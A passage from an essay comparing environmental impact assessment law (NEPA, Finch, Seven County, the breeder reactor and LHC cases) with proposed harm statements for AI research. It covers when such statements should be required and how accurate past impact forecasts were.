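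A year earlier, the UK Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024). A company wanted to pump oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. Its environmental report covered greenhouse gases released at the well site but not those from burning the oil, and the council gave permission on that basis. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision, and the court ruled in her favour by three votes to two.

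The majority relied on undisputed facts. If the wells went ahead, someone would inevitably burn the oil, and the resulting emissions could be estimated by an established method. The council had supplied an estimate during the case. The law set no geographical limit on the effects an assessment must cover, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is released. Refining did not break the link between extracting the oil and these emissions, because it changed neither the oil's basic nature nor its intended use.

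The judges contrasted oil with steel. Steel from a new mill might go into cars, aircraft or many other products, so a planner could reasonably decide that no meaningful estimate of the eventual emissions was possible. The majority thought the High Court was wrong to worry that a ruling for Finch would force steelmakers to assess the emissions of every car.

Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that national governments should deal with downstream emissions and that a county council should not make decisions based on its own views about them. Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court requires assessment of downstream environmental effects* notes that the majority and the dissent disagreed on the result and on almost every step of the reasoning. All five judges did agree, however, that two councils could not give opposite answers about the same kind of well and both be right, whereas two agencies in the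 United States now can if each gives a reasonable explanation.

Voice copying resembles steel more than oil because its uses vary. Film studios can use it for dubbing, people who have lost their voices can use it to speak, and criminals can use it for fraud. Nobody can say in advance how much of the use will be criminal. So even under the British ruling, researchers would probably not have to estimate the fraud, and under the American one, the fraud would count as someone else's project.

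Neither ruling binds a conference, but the reasoning behind them is still useful. A downstream harm is worth estimating if the product has essentially one use and the reader can act on the estimate. If the product has many uses, authors can list possible misuses but cannot say how much harm will follow.

### What courts did next

American judges quickly applied *Seven County* to other projects. The American College of Environmental Lawyers described two 2025 rulings in which the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sided with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines. The first let the commission study a pipeline's border crossing without studying the projects upstream and downstream. The second concerned a pipeline for a gas turbine that would replace a coal-fired unit. In that ruling, the court wrote that "the era of searching NEPA review is over",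 or at least should be. The D.C. Circuit (2025) also observed that replacing the coal unit would significantly reduce greenhouse gases.

The National Law Review reported that in the same case the court recognised for the first time that *Seven County* had overturned its 2017 *Sabal Trail* decision. That decision had required the commission to estimate the emissions from burning a pipeline's gas or explain why it could not.

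Courts have also let agencies leave out cumulative effects. According to Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026), a federal trial court accepted a Forest Service study of a logging project even though the study left out nationwide carbon effects. The Ninth Circuit followed *Seven County* when it let the Forest Service study a mine without considering a separate housing development. Its 2008 ruling on trucks also relied on the definition of a cumulative impact in CEQ's regulations, which CEQ has since rescinded. A court might well decide the truck case differently today, and under the 2026 Act it could no longer cancel an approval because of a faulty study.

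Agencies still have some duty to consider downstream effects. Tyler Welti, a lawyer for companies that seek permits, said in Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* that the risk of losing a lawsuit had fallen but agencies still needed to explain how they chose what to study.

British courts have extended *Finch* to other fossil fuel projects. In September 2024 the High Court cancelled permission for a coal mine near Whitehaven in Cumbria, and in January 2025 a Scottish court found the approvals for the Rosebank oil field and the Jackdaw gas field unlawful for the same reason. All of these projects produce fuel, so the rulings do little to settle what a developer must study when a product has several uses.

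American agencies had been analysing diffuse harms for years before the retreat, so the retreat does not prove that they are unable to. The 2014 statement on the Keystone XL oil pipeline included the greenhouse gases from the oil's whole life cycle. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* points out that this analysis would now be optional. The Supreme Court changed who decides how far an analysis should extend, but agencies can still choose to extend it further.

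### Delay and the missing neighbours

Environmental review handles delayed harm fairly well when the cause is physical. The Horse Hill wells would have produced oil for two decades, and the carbon dioxide from burning it would have warmed the planet for much longer, but chemistry and physics determine most of what happens after the oil burns. The delay between a speech paper and a fraud that draws on it is shorter, but what happens in between depends on what people invent and decide. Whether researchers can foresee those inventions and decisions is a separate question.

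A greater difficulty is the lack of anyone with a reason to object. To sue in a federal court, a person must show a concrete injury, and the Congressional Research Service notes that "generalized grievances" do not count. Climate change harms nearly everyone, but a project's location often gives people nearby a reason to object. The emissions Finch complained about would harm her no more than anyone else, but she lived near the wells and so had a reason to read the planning application. The truck rule was not tied to one place, and states and national organisations objected instead.

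A paper on voice copying has no neighbours to object to it, and few organisations watch for such papers. The people who would gain from it are easier to find than those who would lose. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* criticises a similar imbalance in *Seven County*. If the Board had refused the railway, the owners of the oil, and probably the refineries, could have sued over their lost business. Yet the same chain of cause and effect was too weak to require a study of the damage from the drilling and refining.

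Banks could raise some of the missing objections to voice-copying research, since they often repay fraud victims and know how the fraud works. Groups that represent older people might also object. But they would all need to see the paper before publication, and no conference currently shows it to them.

### Research with identifiable victims

This objection is much weaker for research that is closely linked to a harm. In 2014, Duke University researchers filmed more than 2,000 people walking across campus without getting their individual consent. They later put the footage online for other groups to use in developing tracking software, and took it down in 2019 after critics drew attention to it.

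This project had almost all the features that make it possible to assess the impact of a road through a marsh. It had a site, the campus, and a baseline, which was that no such footage existed. The people affected were students, who could have objected if asked. The filming itself could harm them, whatever anyone decided later. An impact statement written beforehand could have led to practical changes, such as hiring volunteers, blurring faces or limiting who could download the files. It would have been less useful for the later effects, because other groups kept copies and the researchers could not control how they used them.

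Suppose researchers build software that identifies people by their walk, using cameras too far away to show a face. The software has no site, but like oil it has essentially one use. The researchers can safely predict that any buyer will use it to identify people, and they can name likely buyers, such as police forces and border agencies. They can also name people who would have reason to worry, such as protesters or women hiding from violent husbands, and organisations that could speak for them. Oil does its damage whoever burns it, but software that recognises a walk may find a lost child or a dissident, so the researchers can predict its use with more confidence than its harm.

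A third group finds a way around the safeguards of an AI system that millions of people use, and releases working code for the attack. The harm still depends on someone else choosing to use the code, but an attacker could do so the same day without inventing anything. The company that makes the system is easy to identify, has a strong reason to object and can repair the weakness. Security researchers commonly warn the maker and wait before they publish, and a required statement might lead AI researchers without that habit to do the same. A paper that described the weakness only in general terms would be further from the harm, because an attacker would have to work out the rest. Publication also helps people who defend such systems, so the statement should not assume that not publishing is always safer.

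### Sorting research by its closeness to harm

In all three examples, the authors can say roughly who might suffer, and they can do the work differently. The second point matters as much as the first, because most of the improvements in the environmental record are changes of detail, such as a shifted route or a smaller well pad. A statement can lead to such changes only if details of the project affect the harm. The Duke researchers could have blurred faces, but someone who finds a way to train any model twice as fast cannot publish a version that only honest people can use.

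| Research | Nearest environmental case | What a statement could change | What the authors cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage of people who did not consent | Road through a marsh | Whom they film, how they get consent, who can download the files | Later uses of copies |
| Software that identifies individuals | Oil wells at Horse Hill | Who gets the software, and on what terms | How each buyer will behave |
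| Working attack on a system in use | Oil wells, but with a much shorter delay | When they warn the maker, whether they release the code | How many people will use the attack |
| Voice copying | Railway in *Seven County* | Whether they release the model, whether they also publish a way to detect fakes | The paper's share of later fraud |
| Faster training for any model | Steel mill | Very little | Almost all of the harm |

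The comparison fits the first three kinds of research well enough for the environmental record to be a useful guide. It partly fits voice copying, where the authors can describe the danger and take some precautions, but neither they nor a reviewer can tell whether the danger is large enough to justify more. The comparison fails for general methods, mainly because the authors have no estimate of the harm to report and no alternative design to recommend.

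The fourth step of the argument is therefore too sweeping, even though the third may be true of most papers. Conference organizers could still learn something from the few authors who work on identifying people or breaking into systems, even if most authors have nothing useful to write. But general methods may do more harm in total than all other research, just as ordinary power plants together warm the planet more than any single plant does. Even a careful statement about one paper cannot address that combined harm.

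## When should a statement be required? Cases where environmental law reached research

The Duke researchers could protect the students only before they started filming, but the group that copied voices could not know how convincing its fakes would be until it had made some. If the benefit comes from preparing the statement, as Gerrard thinks, researchers should write it while they are still designing the work. If enforcement matters most, the statement should be due while somebody can still withhold money or publication. Critics can object to either date, because researchers writing early would mostly be guessing, and by the later date they would mostly be defending work they had already done.

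### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, which is now named after him, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it cheaply but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why the knowledge comes late. A new technology is still changing, and its effects show only after companies have built it into products and many people have arranged their lives around it, which also makes it hard to change.

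A statement required midway through a project can prevent more harm than one required at the start or the end. Suppose that at the start researchers can foresee 10% of the project's eventual harm and could still prevent 90% of what they foresee. A perfect statement would then prevent 9% of the harm. At the end they can foresee 90% but prevent only 10% of that, which is again 9%. Halfway through, with both figures at 50%, a statement could prevent 25%. These figures are illustrative, and real projects don't change this smoothly.

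*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is not a true dilemma. That seems right, at least in that knowledge and control both come in degrees. Collingridge himself thought people could respond to the dilemma by preferring technologies they could correct later and by proceeding in small steps. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling connect this approach with current ideas about responsible innovation. Even a statement that predicts nothing can help with this if its writers have to name the choices they will be unable to undo.

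American courts faced the timing problem several years before Collingridge's book, when opponents of federal research began to sue under NEPA.

### A reactor that makes its own fuel

The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), which concerned the breeder reactor. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder surrounds its core with the much more common uranium-238, and neutrons from the core turn some of it into plutonium, which is also a fuel. After about ten years, a typical breeder would have made enough plutonium to refuel itself and start another reactor of the same size.

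The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had built small breeder reactors in the 1950s. In 1971 President Nixon committed the country to a working demonstration plant by 1980, and the AEC expected to spend more than $2 billion on the programme. The AEC accepted that it owed an impact statement for each test reactor and demonstration plant, but it would not write a programmatic statement, which would cover the whole programme. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that explained scientific issues to the public, sued to require one.

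The trial judge ruled for the AEC in March 1972. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1972), he held that a statement was due only when someone built a demonstration plant. He had found it hard to say exactly when the duty began. He told the group's lawyer that nobody would demand a statement when Einstein wrote down E = mc², but that it would be far too late once a thousand breeder reactors were running.

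Judge Wright, who had also written *Calvert Cliffs*, wrote the appeals court's opinion. He compared developing a technology to granting a permit, since utilities could not build breeders until somebody had developed them. He also thought that once a government has paid to develop a technology, the money already spent becomes a reason to use it. A statement written after that would be accurate but too late to be useful, while an agency that wrote one too early would have little to report, because NEPA "requires predictions, but not prophecy". The court said an agency should weigh four questions to decide when to write the statement.

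1. How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
2. How much meaningful information is there about its effects, and about the alternatives and their effects?
3. How far is the programme committing resources irretrievably and closing off other options?
4. How severe will the environmental effects be if the technology succeeds?

The agency makes the first decision on when a statement is required, but it has to give reasons if it decides to wait. The judges also suggested that it reconsider regularly, perhaps every year.

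For the breeder, they thought all four answers favoured preparing a statement immediately. The AEC had a detailed schedule running to 1980. It was spending over $100 million a year and admitted that this slowed work on other kinds of breeder. It expected the programme to have produced 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000. The waste would fill nearly seven Olympic swimming pools and stay dangerous for hundreds of years.

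The AEC's best argument was that nobody could yet know the effects, so an impact statement would be guesswork. But it had already published a cost-benefit analysis with projections beyond 2000, and had used that analysis to persuade Congress to fund the programme. The analysis included no figure for environmental costs. The judges saw no reason why the AEC could rely on such forecasts to seek funding but not to prepare an impact statement.

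The institute had not asked the court to halt the programme, so the court only declared that a statement was required. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) nevertheless called the decision a landmark, because earlier NEPA cases had mostly concerned individual projects.

The Supreme Court soon took away much of the legal force of Wright's ruling. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining on the Great Plains, it told judges not to use a balancing test of this kind to decide when an agency still considering a plan must start a statement. The agency must have one ready when it makes a formal proposal. In *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979), the Court held that budget requests do not need statements, which removed one of Wright's two grounds. Since *Seven County*, an agency could also argue that the reactors utilities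 build later are separate projects. The four questions are still a sensible guide for deciding when to ask for a statement, but they no longer determine when American law requires an agency to prepare one.

### What the breeder statement changed

The AEC published a draft in March 1974 and a proposed final version in January 1975. Congress was abolishing the AEC at the time, so the decision passed to the new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which held hearings that May.

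Gus Speth, who had argued the institute's case, was one of the witnesses. Speth and Cochran (1975), in *Reasons for Delaying the Push to Commercialize the Fast Breeder Reactor*, said the statement was too biased for officials to use in making a decision. Among other faults, it did not properly consider their preferred option of delaying the commercial effort for some years and spending the money on solar power and other technologies. They wanted ERDA to cancel the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, and warned that once construction was under way it would be "essentially impossible" to stop the programme.

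In June 1975 ERDA's head found that the proposed statement amply supported continuing the research and the demonstration, but that serious problems remained unsolved, including reactor safety, waste, and plutonium theft. ERDA then treated widespread commercial use as a separate decision for the mid-1980s. This was a real change from the AEC's plan to create a breeder industry while it developed the reactor, and it is the most plausible effect of the statement. But GAO's *Considerations for Commercializing the Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor* (1976) notes that GAO had also concluded in July 1975 that the breeder was still at the research stage, so ERDA might well have slowed down even without a statement.

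Larger changes came later and had other causes. In April 1977 the Carter administration deferred the use of plutonium as a commercial fuel and proposed cancelling Clinch River. By 1980 the expected date for commercial breeders had slipped from 1986 to about 2020. The reasons reported in GAO's *U.S. Fast Breeder Reactor Program Needs Direction* (1980) included lower forecasts of the need for breeders and fear that plutonium fuel would spread nuclear weapons. Speth and Cochran had raised both points in 1975, and Speth joined CEQ under Carter, so the dispute over the statement may have helped their arguments reach the White House. That is hard to show, and weapons experts had worried about plutonium for years independently of NEPA.

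Congress kept funding Clinch River against President Carter's wishes, and President Reagan revived the project in 1981. By the time of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Final Environmental Impact Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program* (1982), a supplement to the 1975 statement, engineers had finished about 90% of the design, and the government had received or ordered about $600 million of hardware. Congress ended the funding in 1983, and the plant was never built. Speth and Cochran were right that the programme would be hard to kill, since it outlasted a president who wanted to end it. But construction of the reactor itself had not started, so their prediction about what would happen after that point was never tested.

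The AEC had expected utilities to build 49 breeders in the 1980s and 453 in the 1990s, but they built none. The appeals court therefore got its first question wrong, because it relied on the people promoting the technology to say how likely it was to succeed. Officials also became less sure of the future as time passed, so waiting doesn't always bring the clearer view that Collingridge's dilemma assumes. The AEC had published a cost-benefit analysis in 1969, but in 1982 the U.S. Department of Energy declined to produce a new one, partly because it thought the future price of coal, the growth of nuclear power and the date of the first commercial breeders were too uncertain. Estimates of American uranium had meanwhile risen by about half, which weakened the case for a reactor designed to save uranium.

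### Bacteria on a potato field

The question of when to require a statement was easier to answer in a dispute over a single experiment. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to protect crops from frost. Some common bacteria make a protein that helps ice form on leaves. Lindow and Panopoulos had removed the gene for this protein and planned to spray the altered bacteria on potato plants, hoping they would crowd out the ordinary bacteria.

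They needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, which had issued safety rules for genetic engineering in 1976. Quimbee's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989) records that NIH published an impact statement on those rules in 1977. The rules then prohibited releasing altered organisms into the environment. NIH later allowed itself to make exceptions but did not write a full statement about releases, so its programmatic statement no longer matched what it was approving.

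NIH's advisers were divided over the first version of the Berkeley proposal in 1982. The scientists then proposed fewer test sites, and NIH approved the experiment in 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued. In May 1984 a trial judge halted the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release.

In February 1985 the D.C. Circuit, in another opinion by Judge Wright, upheld the first order and lifted the second. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the court ruled that NIH had not adequately assessed whether the experiment needed a full statement. NIH's advisers had addressed the possibility that the bacteria would drift off the field in a single sentence. The ruling did not stop laboratory research on the bacteria. It also did not cover companies without federal funding, which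 did not need NIH's approval, though some requested it voluntarily.

EPA took over the review of such releases under pesticide law. Its reviewers considered whether the bacteria would survive, spread and harm other plants, which was roughly what the court had wanted NIH to do. Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) reports that in March of that year a court upheld a company's EPA permit to test similar altered bacteria. EPA suspended the permit soon afterwards, when it learned that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof.

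Lindow sprayed his potatoes in April 1987, almost three years after the trial judge had stopped him. He was testing the same idea, and the most visible addition was monitoring around the field to see whether the bacteria spread, which EPA would probably have wanted without the lawsuit. The scientists had cut the number of test sites in 1983, before anyone sued, because they were trying to satisfy a panel that could refuse permission. This supports the view that a statement needs to be backed by someone who can refuse permission, but it doesn't show that this person has to be a judge.

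The dilemma was mild here because laboratory and greenhouse work had already shown how the bacteria behaved, and none had yet been released in the field. A reviewer could ask how far the wind would carry them and expect an answer. Many kinds of research have a similar step, when something moves from a contained setting to an open one. This is an unusually good time for a statement, because the researchers already know a lot but haven't released anything yet.

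### The collider and the end of the world

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine on the Swiss-French border that smashes particles together at very high energy. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes Wagner as a retired radiation safety officer and Sancho as a Spanish science writer. They feared the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that the United States had helped pay for the collider and therefore owed an impact statement.

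In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit over the Large Hadron Collider because American funding did not make it a major federal action, so NEPA did not apply. According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009), the United States contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the cost (and under 7% of the $8 billion price that Scientific American gave). The United States also had no control over how CERN, the European organisation that owns the collider, ran it.

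In 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected Wagner's appeal on different grounds, holding that he had no standing, or right to bring the case. The judges did not accept a speculative fear of a future disaster as a concrete injury. Wagner also had to show that the defendants had caused the injury and that the court could remedy it. CERN had built the collider, and the United States was only an observer on CERN's council, so CERN could have gone ahead whatever an American agency wrote.

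The standing test in the breeder case was much easier to meet. The Scientists' Institute did not have to show that a reactor would hurt anyone. Its work was to inform the public, and the court counted it as an injury that the AEC's refusal to write a statement made that work harder. A similar group might have met the standing rule that stopped Wagner, but its case would still have failed for lack of federal control. The D.C. Circuit itself backed away from this theory of injury in 1991, and the 2026 Act's requirement of direct harm makes it even harder to use.

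These rulings leave a gap for unlikely catastrophes. Suppose an experiment has a one in a hundred million chance of destroying the world. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, so the expected loss is 67 lives, which would be a serious accident at any laboratory. Yet each person's risk is tiny, so no one has the kind of injury that courts recognise. Neither court had to decide whether the collider was safe. Physicists working for CERN had examined its safety and pointed out that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

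From 1986, CEQ's rules required agencies to discuss even an unlikely catastrophe if credible scientific evidence supported the possibility and it was not pure conjecture. CEQ withdrew that rule with the others in 2025, but a research funder could still adopt it. That would be better than requiring a statement about every imaginable catastrophe, because anyone can imagine one. Applicants would have to explain how the disaster could happen and what evidence bears on it, without inventing a probability.

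When the government funds only part of a project, courts look mainly at how much control it has. The AEC ran the breeder programme, and NIH could refuse the Berkeley experiment, but the United States could not tell CERN what to do. Its best chance to ask for a study was in 1997, when it agreed to contribute and could still have attached conditions. By 2008 the collider was finished and most of the money was spent. American law now also exempts some projects because the federal contribution is small. A fixed percentage or dollar limit is easy to apply but works poorly for research, because a funder with a 10% share may be able to insist on changes before it signs, while one with a 60% share may have little influence once it has paid. If five funders each provide a fifth of the money, each can also leave it to the others to request a study unless they agree on who will do so.

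### Applying the 1973 questions to an AI programme

Suppose a public funder is considering a three-year, $3 million programme to build a chatbot that talks people out of false beliefs about medicine. The same skill could help someone sell quack cures or mislead voters. After a year, the researchers find that the chatbot changes the minds of one in ten people, and one in five when it knows their age, job and politics. Two years later they submit a paper and plan to release the model with it.

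| Question from the breeder case | Proposal | First results | Submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it work, and how soon? | The applicants promise that it will | It works in a small trial | It works |
| What do people know about its effects? | The kinds of misuse, but not how serious they are | Personal details double its effect | How well it persuades, but not who will misuse it |
| What can nobody undo? | Almost nothing | $1 million spent, one set of volunteers' data collected | All the money spent, methods described in talks |
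| How bad could it be? | Possibly serious | Serious if the effect holds up outside the trial | Serious |

If the researchers can tell the funder in their proposal that the chatbot will persuade millions of people to get vaccinated, they can also say what would happen if it persuaded millions to stop taking their medicine. They will be tempted to say that it is too early to discuss harm, but the appeals court's reply to the AEC applies to them too. An applicant who is too uncertain to discuss misuse should be equally modest about the benefits.

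But they cannot yet know that the chatbot's persuasive power comes from personal details. They learn that from the first results, when they can still redirect two years of work. They could drop the feature, keep it inside the laboratory, or spend some of the remaining money on helping people recognise this kind of persuasion. At submission they know more about how well the chatbot works, but it is too late for most of these choices. They can still decide whether to release the model and the conversations used to train it. Taken together, the answers to the four questions favour requiring the main statement when the first results come in.

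The right date for a statement depends on the kind of research. A project that collects footage, as Duke's did, needs a statement before filming starts. Finding an attack on a widely used AI system does little harm until the code is released, so a statement shortly before publication would be early enough. No date works well for a general method of training models faster, because the researchers have little to report at any point.

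Conferences can ask for a statement only when a paper is nearly finished, and grant panels mostly ask before the work begins. Neither has much to do with a project after its first year. But funders often require annual progress reports, where they could ask whether enough has changed to justify a statement now, as the court wanted the AEC to ask itself every year. Most researchers could answer no in a sentence, but those who had found something like the effect of personal details would have to write more.

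Researchers who have to answer the same question at all three points will probably paste in the same answer each time, as critics of environmental statements would predict. It would be better to ask about the participants and their data at the start, about surprises in the middle, and about release at the end.

### Finding the best date

The environmental studies cannot settle when a statement should be required, because they did not compare similar projects whose statements were due at different times. A research funder could make that comparison by randomly assigning new grants to four groups, with a statement due at the proposal, after the first results, before publication, or not at all. It would have to keep each project's original plan and ask reviewers who did not know which group the project was in to compare it with what the researchers eventually did and released.

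The funder would need about 800 projects, 200 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a well-timed statement at the usual 5% threshold. This assumes that without any statement, 10% of projects make a change that reduces a harm, and that a well-timed statement raises that to 20%. Telling a good date from a slightly better one would take many more projects. Only a large funder or several working together could run the experiment. They should leave out research that harms people while it is under way, because nobody should delay that review for an experiment.

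Reviewers would have to judge how much each change mattered rather than just count changes, because authors who are asked for a statement late may make many small ones, such as adding a warning to a web page. Reviewers would also have to check several years later whether anyone had misused the work in the way the authors feared. If early statements led to larger changes but most of the feared harms never appeared, the funder would still have to decide whether the precautions had worked or the researchers had guarded against the wrong things.

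## Can researchers foresee the harms?

Good timing helps only if researchers have something useful to write in the statement. Karkkainen doubted that environmental agencies usually did, because their predictions are inexact and nobody has to check them later. A few researchers have checked such predictions against finished projects.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987) includes Paul Culhane's audit of 29 American impact statements. His team picked them from a random sample of 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, and the projects included dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing developments. The statements contained 1,105 forecasts, but fewer than a quarter included a number, and only one included a numerical probability.

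The team tried to establish what had happened for 239 of the forecasts, and rated a forecast "close" if it was perfectly or very nearly right. Sixty-five were close and another four were complicated but arguably accurate, together making up 29%. Only 15 forecasts, or 6%, plainly contradicted events. Most of the rest fell in between, and 64 of those agreed with the outcome mainly because they were vague. For example, officials forecast that schools in St. Paul, Minnesota, had "sufficient capacity" for the children from a new apartment complex. The local school had so many empty places that its enrolment could have doubled without proving them wrong.

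Some environmental impact predictions were wrong. The Army Corps of Engineers deepened a shipping channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it. Afterwards the number of large ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25, because the power station they supplied had closed. In suburban Virginia, the federal housing department wrote that there was "no possibility" of bullets from a nearby firing range overshooting it. In April 1983, bullets fired by a military police unit hit several of the new houses.

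Both forecasts failed because of what people did, but that may not be a bad sign for AI, since Culhane found that social forecasts had the best average rating and economic ones the worst. It is more worrying that the most controversial forecasts, presumably the ones decision-makers most need, did worse than any of these groups. None of them was rated close to the actual outcome.

Predictions for British projects appear to have been more accurate. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. Of the 488 predictions that could be tested, 383 (79%) were judged accurate or nearly accurate. *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) had reported similar preliminary results from eight projects, where 57% of the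 366 predictions were testable and nearly three-quarters of those were accurate.

The 79% excludes the 377 predictions that Wood and colleagues could not test because the data were missing, the wording was vague or the effect was not yet due. The true share of accurate predictions could be anywhere from 44%, if all of those were wrong, to 88%, if all were right.

The Australian results look worse, partly because accuracy was measured differently. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements in 1991 and found that their predictions were less than 50% accurate. The average was 44%, based on how close each numerical prediction came to the actual impact. This is a much harder test than whether a prediction was roughly right. Predictions were also less accurate where the damage turned out worse than expected (33%) than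 where it did not (53%). Underestimates matter more because a developer who expects too little damage will take too few precautions.

Auditors found few complete surprises. Culhane's informants identified three unanticipated effects across 29 projects, only one of them harmful, and Wood and colleagues found six across 28. The auditors probably missed some, because nobody monitors for effects they don't expect. Even so, people who write environmental statements seem fairly good at naming the kinds of harm a project may do, but much worse at estimating how large those harms will be.

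Dipper's review of the literature found that checking predictions afterwards was not widespread among agencies and developers. Bailey and Hobbs, in *Environmental auditing*, reported encouraging accuracy for predictions about artificial waterways in Western Australia, but they could not check many of the predictions because monitoring data were lacking. Vague predictions also protect the people who write them. EIANZ, the professional body for Australia and New Zealand, suggests in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that practitioners leave out their doubts partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge.

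### What an agency has to foresee

Under NEPA an agency has to study only effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase that Congress wrote into the Act in 2023 after agencies had used it for decades. Kenta Tsuda, a Boston lawyer, reviewed how courts had applied this idea to uncertain effects. Tsuda, in *Administrative Bulkheads* (2021), found two rules that judges had gradually developed. The first asks whether the agency's action would cause the effect closely enough, much as a court does when someone sues over an accident. The second asks whether the effects are significant once the agency has discounted each by its probability:

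expected impact = (probability of effect 1 × its size) + (probability of effect 2 × its size) + …

In 1983, a federal appeals court let the Department of Transportation skip a full study of moving radioactive material by road. The department had estimated that a catastrophic accident in a city would happen once in 300 million years.

Tsuda objects that agencies almost never know such probabilities, and that the rule gives them no way to account for errors in their estimates. Suppose, for example, there is a 1% chance that the department's model is badly wrong, in which case the true rate is one accident in 10,000 years. The overall rate is then about one in a million years, 300 times the official estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

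Courts have disagreed about how to treat risks that nobody can quantify. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not ignore a possible terrorist attack on a fuel store just because the risk was unquantifiable. Three years later another appeals court let the agency leave a possible air attack on a New Jersey reactor out of its review, mainly because the harm would depend on other people's acts.

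CEQ's 1978 rules had offered a different solution. If an agency could not find out how severe an effect might be, or the research would cost too much, it had to describe the worst case. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983), by CEQ's former general counsel, defended this as a simple requirement for rare but important circumstances. But CEQ later thought that judges were using it to demand more than was reasonable, and complained that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" (Council on Environmental Quality, 1985).

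The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) then replaced the requirement with its rule that agencies consider unlikely catastrophes when credible evidence supports them. Agencies also had to disclose what information was missing and obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant, as the Department of Energy's *CEQ Notice of Final Rulemaking* (2018) summarises. If they could not get it, they had to summarise the existing evidence and assess the effects using generally accepted scientific methods. The Supreme Court approved the change in *Robertson*.

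A duty to look for missing information would suit AI research too, because researchers can often get useful information with little effort. The group that copied voices could play samples to volunteers and count how many were fooled, or ask a bank's fraud department what criminals still found difficult.

### Why better information may not be enough

Tsuda doubts that collecting more information would prevent most serious failures. Much of what officials need is scattered among local people and companies, some of whom gain by withholding it, and a few officials have to process whatever they receive. Officials also tend to prepare for the last disaster. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, American regulators seem to have worried too much about hurricanes, after the recent Hurricane Katrina, and too little about a deepwater blowout. Critics later told them to concentrate on blowouts,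 which Tsuda thinks may repeat the mistake.

Tsuda's alternative is modelled on a ship's bulkheads, which keep a leak in one compartment from flooding the rest. An agency would have to presume that any effect spreading beyond the local area was significant, and write a full statement unless it could show otherwise. It would still need to predict which natural systems a project might damage, but not how likely the damage was. Because large risks would mean more work, agencies would favour smaller projects, where they could make mistakes and learn from them. Tsuda accepts that they would also give up some worthwhile large projects.

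If a conference copied this rule literally, almost every paper would need a full statement, since anyone in the world can download one. The rule makes more sense for model releases. A model that stays on the laboratory's own computers poses a fairly local risk, because the researchers can watch how people use it and switch it off. They can do neither once they publish the model's files. The rule could therefore require a much fuller statement before they publish the files than before they run the experiment, even if they had no idea how likely misuse was.

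### Failures of imagination

When NeurIPS introduced its impact statement requirement in 2020, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford responded with *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. They argued that research on harmful AI relied on a few familiar examples and two narrow categories: systems that distribute opportunities unfairly, and systems that demean or stereotype people. In their view, researchers who worked through those categories would miss harms that depended on where a system was used or that fell on people who never used it. They recommended considering a wider range of affected people and how much control each had over the system. Few researchers had written impact statements at the time, and the paper did not test whether its advice led to better predictions.

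Others have since tested tools meant to help people foresee harms. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built *BLIP*, which collects and sorts undesirable consequences of technology described in online articles. In two studies with 15 computer science researchers, participants listed more consequences, and a wider variety, with *BLIP* than from memory or by searching online. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested *Farsight* with 42 people who were designing applications for language models. The tool shows users news of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest who might be harmed and how. After using it, participants were better at identifying harms on their own.

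Panels of outsiders can also widen the list of expected harms. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Anticipating impacts*, asked 119 news readers, content creators and technology developers to write scenarios about generative AI in the news, and found that the groups expected different harms. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) took a simpler approach, designing a written template with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment.

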